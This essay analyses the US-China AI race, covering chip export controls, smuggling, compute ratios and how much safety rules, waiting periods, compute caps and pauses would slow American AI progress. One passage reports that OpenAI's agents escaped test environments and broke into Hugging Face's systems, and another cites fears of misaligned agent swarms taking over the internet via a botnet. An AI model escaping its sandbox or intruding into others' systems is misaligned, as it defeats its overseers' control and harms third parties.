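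The compute advantage seems to hold Chinese developers back. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in May that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept far more compute, but no Chinese model had matched the American ones on Epoch's index by December. In January 2026 managers at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up and partly blamed American chip controls. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected that they said this to lobby Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia chips.

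### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 export controls limited the performance of chips that could be sold to China. Nvidia made versions that fell just under the limits, which Washington tightened a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new rules. In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, but later agreed to approve limited sales.

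In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might let China buy a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with "30% to 50%" taken off. The likely candidate was the B30A, which had half the performance of the best Blackwell chip at about half the price. A Chinese company could therefore buy twice as many and link them together. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that a training cluster built this way would cost only about 20 percent more than an American one.

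In November, Trump refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China. In December, his administration decided to allow sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation and almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Commerce Department issued a rule on these sales on January 13, 2026.

Smugglers were also moving chips into China throughout this period. Alexander writes that the chips mainly pass through Singapore and Malaysia, and that the American bureau responsible for stopping the smuggling gets about $50 million a year for work on chips. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that supports the controls, complains that American policy and enforcement have drifted.

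### What chip sales would do to the lead

In October 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. It expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. It assumed that three quarters of these, about 5.17 million, would stay in the United States and the rest would go to partner countries. It expected Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000, so the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China.

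Smuggling changes the result greatly because Chinese production is so small. If smugglers took 4 percent of planned American output, China would get about 276,000 more B300-equivalents, more than it would make itself. The American advantage would fall to a factor of between 11 and 12, which Alexander rounds to ten. The table gives the October scenarios and, for the H200, a second set of estimates from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025).

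| Chips reaching China in 2026 | Compute the US adds for each unit China adds |
|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling only | 11 to 12 |
| Unlimited sales of the H200 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| B30A sales at China's pre-2022 share of Nvidia's revenue | 4 |
| Large B30A sales, as Astral Codex Ten reports them | About 2 |
| Large sales of comparable chips by all American companies | 0.9, so China adds slightly more |

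The range for the H200 is wide because it depends on how many chips China wants and on whether American companies use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't. The uncertainty about arithmetic is also why the December estimate for no sales or smuggling ran from 21 to 49.

These ratios describe one year's new chips, and the ratio of total compute changes more slowly. Suppose the United States starts with the institute's ratio of five units of compute to China's one and, for illustration, doubles its stock in a year. Its overall advantage would rise from 5 to about 6.9 if it added 11 times as much compute as China, and fall to about 2.9 if it added only twice as much.

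China hesitated to buy the chips, although the scenarios with large sales assumed that it would. Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying the H20 before the H200 decision. In early 2026 eWeek reported that Beijing had urged some companies to pause H200 purchases and use Chinese chips instead. Egypt Independent reported that China had not officially cleared H200 imports even though Trump had approved the exports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said this put Beijing in a difficult position because Chinese chipmakers couldn't supply the volume that developers needed.

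The B30A scenarios did not happen, since Trump refused the sale. The number of H200s that eventually reached China is less clear. The institute expected Chinese companies to want more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions, and Carnegie's analysts thought the important difference was between a few hundred thousand and several million. Parrack's 2026 estimate of nine to one would be surprising if China had received millions. In late November Ahmed still named export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs. The evidence so far fits the smuggling scenario, perhaps with modest sales as well, better than the two-to-one scenario.

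### Do controls help China build its own chips?

Some critics think the controls will eventually cause the United States to lose its lead. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the customers and income to improve. Some also argue that Chinese developers have learned from scarcity to do more with fewer chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell only chips that match what China can already produce in commercial quantities. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of faster progress in American chip design. The proposal also recognizes the serious danger of selling too many of these chips.

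Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wants its own chip industry in any case. Anthropic has an interest in the controls, but its point that China launched its big chip programmes years before them is easy to check. Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, and its ban on buying the H20 suggests that it is willing to. Anthropic also argues that finding more efficient algorithms takes compute, so developers with more chips find more of them.

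China still makes very few AI chips. The Institute for Progress collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 4 percent of American production. The estimates for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent of a larger American total. Between 5 and 20 percent of the AI chips Huawei makes work, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Memory also limits production, because China was on course to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only about 55,000 B300-equivalents. Huawei would need to use its stock of foreign memory to make more.

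Even these figures may overstate what China can make alone. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by late 2025 contained processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea, which Chinese buyers had stockpiled before the rules tightened. But most of the figures are forecasts based on models of factory capacity, and the think tank that collected them wants the controls to stay.

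Chinese output is also growing. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the start. But Huawei doesn't plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. If the critics are right that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, most of the harm to the United States will come after that. If either took effect in 2027, a pause in American training would give Huawei little time to close the gap in compute, whereas large sales of American chips could close much of it within a year.

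## How much different safety measures slow American progress

If the American lead is four to eight months, a delay of a few days would hardly matter, but a delay of a year would put China ahead unless much of that delay also applied to Chinese developers. Proposals for restraint would cause delays across that whole range, depending mostly on which resources each measure uses up.

| What the measure uses up | Example | Estimated delay in American capability |
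|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | Safety frameworks and incident reports | A few days |
| Time before release | Thirty days of government testing | Little or none in research, about thirty days in products |
| Time before one training run | Anthropic's six-week delay | Two to three days |
| Time before a model may help build the next | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About two months for full automation of AI research, more for later milestones |
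| Research compute | A rule that at most 15 percent of a company's compute may go to improving models | About a year |
| Everything | A full pause | Roughly the length of the pause |

Analysts estimate how much a safety rule slows American AI progress by adding up what the rule costs, simulating progress with and without it, or looking at what happened after a government imposed one. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because that would require watching the same companies develop AI both with and without the rule. Adding up costs works best for rules that require money and staff. Most estimates for rules that take time or computing power come from simulations.

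### What disclosure laws cost developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

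Legislators left out several of the costlier parts of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines based on computing costs. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois has passed a law of this kind too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.)

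Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten that such laws add about 1 percent to training costs has four steps:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year.
2. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work itself.
3. In 2025 he expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. The tests would therefore add about a thousandth.
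4. People who work at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, which gives 1 percent.

The arithmetic is right, and it is conservative on one point. The share is a thousandth for a $25 billion training run, but it would be a third of that for a $75 billion run. The last step is the weakest, because nine tenths of the final figure is based on what unnamed people told him.

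The result also depends on how much a company spends on training. The tests alone would add 2.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run, or 25 percent if the tenfold allowance applied. SB 53 makes such a burden less likely because it leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. A small developer can therefore choose cheaper tests than OpenAI's.

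Alexander's rule that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years converts these percentages into time. An extra 1 percent means a delay of two to three days. With the audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next, the total is three to six days. If he has underestimated the cost tenfold, and it is really 10 percent, the delay is two to four weeks.

He also considers ten rules that each add 10 percent to the cost of training. Together they would multiply that cost by about 2.6, equivalent to a delay of five to ten months, which could use up the whole lead. This gives some support to people who oppose a law that adds little cost because they expect others to follow. Three states already have frontier AI laws, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

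The evidence so far from companies that comply with SB 53 is indirect, but it fits a low estimate of how much the law slows them. OpenAI fought SB 1047, but in August 2026 it called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that the law seriously slowed would be unlikely to ask for more of it, although a big company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

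Anthropic's progress is also hard to reconcile with a large slowdown from SB 53. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's November 2026 estimate that the company was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. SB 53 had been in force for ten months by then. The law could still have delayed Anthropic by a few days, but the estimate is too rough to show so short a delay.

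Closer supervision would cost more. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, proposed in a ballot measure, to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. Even if one company paid all of that, it would be on the scale of the $25 million in Alexander's second step. The office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment decisions in response. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards, so SB 53's low cost may not be a good guide to the cost of future California rules.

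AI may also do more of the compliance work. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile the reports and watch for incidents. If so, the staff cost of a given rule would fall over time.

### Why rules on users can cost more

A rule covering everyone who uses AI for important decisions may apply to thousands of organisations. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was such a rule, but the state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement is narrower and applies from January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

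A small duty adds up to a lot of work when many organisations have it. California officials estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to meet the state's new privacy rules on risk assessment, which resemble parts of Colorado's law. If 10,000 businesses had to comply, a number chosen only for illustration, they would spend 1.2 million hours, which is a year's work for about 600 people.

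The official figure may also be too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* asked chatbots to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year and 150 to 240 for later years, for which official estimates are 18 to 36 hours. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and the paper calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Colorado may not have an official figure at all. The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, complained in October that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

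Another California bill, AB 1018, would regulate automated decisions about housing, jobs, credit, health care and education. StateScoop reported that a state senate committee estimated the bill could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mainly for things like audits, staff and training. Alexander's 1 percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, so one state's public agencies might spend as much as he allows for a frontier developer, not counting what private businesses would spend.

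Compliance budgets also leave out the harm that worries Alexander most. Besides the organisations that never adopt AI, some start-ups might fail early, and customers might be afraid to leave a big company with good lawyers because it seemed the safe choice. These effects would slow the spread of AI through the economy, which is the area where China is strongest. They would do little to delay the next frontier model, unless weak demand eventually left developers with less money for chips.

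### Testing before release

The thirty days of voluntary testing in Trump's June order would delay products more than research, because a developer can keep using the model internally.

The delay also doesn't accumulate. If a company had planned to release models on days 100, 200 and 300, a thirty-day test would move the releases to days 130, 230 and 330, so customers would get each model thirty days late. The ninety-day period in the earlier draft would also delay each release by a fixed amount, but it would cost more in lost sales.

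Research slows down if testers find a fault and the company has to take people off other work to fix it. It also slows down if the company can't use the model internally until a test is finished, as under a waiting period.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements. The fourth is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could later lengthen it. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day version.

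annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a version that an auditor could check. The developer would send the auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, its staff could use that version of the model only for safety testing, although they could go on training it. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because some faults in more capable models take longer to find. In an emergency the auditor could let the company use one named version early.

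The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has simulated waits of both lengths. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports how much they would delay two milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and a company can fully automate its research. The second is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
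|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. Lifland assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies might be able to use many small improvements immediately, which would shorten the real delay. The 14-day figures depend on companies keeping to the wait throughout the takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

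Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They note that Amodei hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two", which is much longer than either delay.

The delay is this short because research continues during the wait. Staff keep using the best model that has finished its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. As an invented example, suppose the newest model would double the speed of research and the one from 60 days earlier raises it by 80 percent. Research then runs at 90 percent (1.8/2) of the speed it could have reached, and the company loses about 36 days in a year. When progress accelerates, models improve more in 60 days, so the loss grows. This is probably why the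 later milestones move by more than the length of the wait.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14 days are absurdly few. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models will bring the company to a critical level of capability. If all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. The simulated delays of four to five weeks are less than half of that, which is reasonable if research continues during those 14-day periods.

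The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement, so it has some reason to show that Amodei's measures are too weak. But it also supports waiting periods. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

A more serious doubt concerns the model behind all these figures. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether an improvement on a test has any real value. With no restraint at all, that uncertain assumption moved the projected automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a far longer delay than a 90-day wait causes. The simulations are therefore weak evidence for any exact figure, but better evidence that a 90-day wait delays progress by months rather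 than days or years.

A delay of months still matters for competition with China. If the delay did not slow Chinese developers at all, two months would erase a quarter to a half of the current American lead, and five months could erase all of it. Opponents of a 60-to-90-day wait therefore have a much stronger case than opponents of SB 53.

### Why delaying one training run does so little

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In Lifland's modelling, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The median delay is about a twentieth of the postponement. The 14-day wait is a third as long as the postponement but would cause several times the delay if it applied throughout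 the takeoff.

The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing ideas on smaller models and improving the data, with help from the models they already have, and then apply what they learn to the large run. The chips reserved for that run can do other work in the meantime, and developers can also improve an existing model with further training after pretraining.

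The postponement also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model, so researchers are always using a slightly older tool than they could. That slows their work a little every day, which loses more time overall than the single postponement.

People who make the China argument often treat a six-week pause in one activity as a loss of six weeks of the lead. In this case, that would overstate the delay by a factor of 14 to 21. A longer pause could cause more delay per week, because after several months researchers might run out of useful things to learn from small models and need the results of a large run.

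### Caps on research compute

A cap limits the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose a limit of 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

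In their example, a company without restraint spends about 66 percent of its compute on improving models and 19 percent on serving customers. Under one milder version of the plan, it spends about 20 percent on improving models and 51 percent on serving customers. The company keeps all its chips and moves most of the compute it takes from research to serving customers. A cap could therefore slow the development of better models while helping the United States use the ones it has.

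A formula gives a rough check on the estimate of a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this version, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour (people and AI systems) stays the same while research compute falls from 66 to 15 percent of the total, the speed of research falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51 percent of what it was. At half speed, a result that was a year away arrives a year late. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.5 and almost the same slowdown.

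The agreement is encouraging, but the check omits two factors. AI systems that do research also run on chips, and Larsen and Dean count their work under the cap, so research labour would fall too and the slowdown would be greater. Companies also keep buying chips, which would weaken the slowdown over time. If their total compute grows by 180 percent a year, the rate ronbodkin uses, a company that cut its research share from 66 to 15 percent would have as much research compute as before after about 17 months. To keep research at the reduced speed, a government would have to keep lowering the cap.

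Other versions are much stricter. In August Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving models. By the same formula, research would run at about a third of its former speed.

A company could try to evade a cap by labelling capability research as safety research or by using chips elsewhere. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, disclose how they split their compute and let an outside auditor verify the split. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest disclosing this every two weeks, at first through the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. They admit their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6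 percent.

Whether a cap on compute or a waiting period for new models slows research more depends partly on why research has sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have given its faster researchers more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, a cap would slow research more than METR's estimate suggests, and a waiting period would slow it less.

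In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, rate compute caps as equally good as deployment lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does more of the work. Lifland and Dean would combine the two if politics allowed it.

Moving compute to safety research can leave the pace of capability progress unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive later if the extra chips for safety come from capability research, but on the same dates as before if they come from customers, who then get worse or scarcer service. A requirement to devote more compute to safety could therefore reduce American sales somewhat without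 reducing the country's lead in capability, although over time lower sales would leave less money for chips.

Governments could also slow the growth of compute, for example by limiting new data centres. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the logarithm of that length, so a capability that was two years away would be four years away. The model assumes that developing better algorithms also requires compute for experiments. If AI could keep improving AI without more chips, limiting compute would cause less delay.

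### A full pause

How much a pause delays progress depends on what it stops. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped only the largest training runs. Companies could have kept running smaller experiments, improving their data and developing new products. The delay would probably have been less than six months, for the same reasons that Anthropic's postponement slows progress so little, although nobody tested this.

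Lifland and colleagues describe a measure closer to a complete stop. A government would make companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, leaving none for training or experiments. A six-month pause like this would delay American capability by about six months. People could still think up new methods, but they couldn't test them on a company's chips.

Companies might regain some of the lost time after a restriction ends by rapidly using the chips and ideas they accumulated during it. Researchers call this an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress follows a limit on training compute only if progress can largely return to where it would have been and the limit either ends suddenly or is evaded by companies. A government could reduce the effect by lifting a pause in stages.

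An overhang means that a pause would reduce the American lead by less, but would also do less for safety. If companies recovered four months of a six-month pause within weeks, the lasting delay would be only two months, and the systems people were worried about would arrive soon after the pause ended. Opponents therefore can't consistently argue both that a pause would lose the lead for good and that progress would catch up as soon as it ended.

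### China's own rules

China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States, which makes it the best real example of a country trying to compete under binding rules. According to Sheehan, the Chinese Communist Party began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and then restricted deepfakes. The most important regulation came in 2023 and covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Later rules cover labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

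China's 2023 regulation requires developers to register their models with the government and test them before public release. Developers must ask a model thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be ones regulators consider correct. They must also screen the training data. The regulation's main purpose is to protect censorship, so it is not safety regulation in the sense that American campaigners mean. Like safety regulation, though, it requires developers to spend staff time and complete paperwork before release.

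Sheehan found that the tests slowed Chinese companies down at first. Some waited several months to learn whether they could release a model. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. In mid-2023 the best Chinese models were already far behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead, the leading Chinese companies produced models that could compete with American ones.

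The regulators' methods seem to have limited the damage. They issued narrow rules quickly, revised them and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Officials who had a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from frequent meetings with developers, and Sheehan says enforcement became more streamlined and reasonable as a result. A law of the same length might burden American companies more if the officials enforcing it lacked that experience.

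Rules may still slow progress. Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China to catch up, and he gives most of the credit to researchers, engineering and large technology companies. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules. The harm from the rules also includes the companies that gave up on generative AI, which a comparison of the best surviving models leaves out.

China was also catching up, which is easier than leading, so a few months' delay may have set it back less than it would set back the leader. Developers had to pass the tests only before releasing a model to the public, so they could continue their research while they waited. The Chinese case is therefore most useful for judging American rules on testing before release, and provides little evidence about waiting periods or caps.

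China's experience counts against the broad claim Cruz and Vance made in 2025 that heavy regulation would by itself lose America the AI race. China narrowed the gap while enforcing far stricter rules than any American proposal for testing and disclosure. American companies regained some of their advantage in the past year, and Sheehan credits their capital and computing power, which again suggests that chips and money matter more than rules of this kind.

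### Forced stops at American companies

There is less evidence from the United States. The Trump administration's brief ban on Anthropic's best models in June 2026 would have slowed the company's research only if its own staff also lost access to them. Less than five months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, so the ban evidently did no lasting harm to its pace, though the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to rule out the loss of a week or two.

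OpenAI's recent setbacks suggest that delays happen even when no rule requires them. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months. Over the summer, its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

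Parrack argues that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these accidents to lose no time overall. That depends on whether a slower schedule would have prevented them, which is plausible for an escape from a badly secured test and less so for a training run that failed for technical reasons. If a 60-day wait prevented a 30-day shutdown, the net delay would be shorter than in any of the simulations, because they compare restraint with a race in which nothing goes wrong.

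## Spending a lead on safety

If the United States is eight months ahead of China, it can delay its next systems by up to eight months before China passes it. Some supporters of restraint therefore treat the lead as time the country can spend on making AI safer, whereas Trump gives it as a reason not to slow down.

Amodei described the idea to ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that making its own systems safe and still lead. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. He called that "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". He also admitted that his plan for avoiding it might be futile.

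As Bauschard reports it, Amodei's September 2026 essay argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects that Chinese developers would then run the risks American companies were trying to avoid. If nothing went wrong, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He was agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had warned a few days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

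### How much there is to spend

The formula for the lead can be rearranged to give the size of the budget. If the United States wants to keep a reserve of R months, the longest delay it can afford is:

d = (L + r − R) / (1 − k)

Read literally, Amodei's condition allows R to be zero, but that would leave the two countries level, which he had told ChinaTalk he wanted to avoid. His 2025 example was more cautious, using only a quarter of the lead. The table assumes that China does not choose to slow down.

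| American lead | Delay that uses a quarter of the lead | Delay that uses all of it | Delay that uses all of it if half passes through to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The leads in the first two rows match the range that tests of released models support. A quarter of such a lead is one or two months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which might just fit within that time. The same rule would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is more than a quarter of the lead.

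Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. An eight-month lead is too short to allow that under his condition, unless much of the American delay also holds China back. He is asking for chip controls to extend the lead and for talks to get China to slow down too.

A country can also spend a lead in compute on safety. Ryan Greenblatt suggests democracies could spend only as much compute on capabilities as their adversary does and give the rest to safety. If the United States had nine times China's compute, it would keep a ninth of its own for capability research. That research would run at (1/9)^0.45, or about 37 percent, of its former speed under Greenblatt's formula, assuming the same amount of labour, so six months of progress would take about 16 months.

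Greenblatt doubts that this would gain much time when it matters most. Once AI systems do the research themselves, progress may be so fast that cutting compute by a factor of five to ten would add little time. The formula implies that such a cut would make research two to three times slower, so a dangerous step that would have taken one month would take two or three.

### Three bills to lengthen the lead

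Amodei prefers to lengthen the lead with export controls because, as he told ChinaTalk, accelerating leaves less time to be careful. His November essay asks Congress for three bills, as Mowshowitz notes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, in data centres abroad.
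- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, to catch smugglers.
- The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It would restrict sales of critical tools to advanced factories in China, and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules.

Most of these details come from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The MATCH Act has a deadline because American controls don't stop allied companies from supplying China. Allies that miss it would face similar restrictions themselves, according to Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026). The tools include deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns on silicon, as CNAS (2026) explains. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security,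 a think tank.)

None of the three bills had become law by December 5, 2026. In July, senators put them into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, after negotiators had shortened the Blackwell ban from two years, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Banks sponsors the OVERWATCH bill in the Senate. Semafor reported that in August the White House opposed all three bills, while conservative groups including Heritage Action pressed House leaders to keep them.

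The bills' odds improved in November, after news of allegations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said Congress was now more likely to act. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the defence package. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include them. Congress still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

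Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign this one because he wants the money in it. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

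### From chip controls to safer systems

Under the plan, controls widen the gap with China, the wider gap lets American companies develop AI more slowly, and the companies put the extra time into alignment and security.

The first step works only if a shortage of chips is what holds China back and the controls keep chips out. The three bills differ in how much they would add. Trump refused Blackwell sales in November 2025, so the OVERWATCH Act's ban on those sales would mainly stop him from changing his mind. A ban on sales protects the current lead but probably doesn't lengthen it.

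The Chip Security Act could do more, because smuggling is already happening. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. In the Institute for Progress's 2025 scenarios, smuggling cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 31:1 to between 11:1 and 12:1. If tracking stopped half the smuggling, the advantage would be about 17:1, based on the same figures. By Alexander's rule for converting compute into time, that improvement would add two to four months to the lead, but only after several years of new chips had shifted the balance of total compute.

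The MATCH Act would take longer still. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which supports the bill, puts Huawei's output this year at less than 1 percent of American-designed chip production after adjusting for quality. Slowing such a small producer hardly changes the present ratio, though it could keep Huawei from catching up later. Restrictions on servicing might work faster because Chinese factories already own many foreign tools, but negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML get American permission first.

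Chinese developers can also respond by using their chips more efficiently, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes. The controls may therefore add less to the lead in models than the chip ratio suggests.

Timing is a problem for the second step. In September Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A law passed in December 2026 could stop some chips from reaching China by then, but most of its effect on Chinese models would come later. In 2027 American companies would mostly be using up the lead they already have. The controls would help more if the dangerous period lasted until 2030, the latest date Amodei gave ChinaTalk for the critical years of competition.

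The lead is also of little use if Chinese spies can steal a model while its developer is still testing it, so security work protects the lead even though it uses some of that time.

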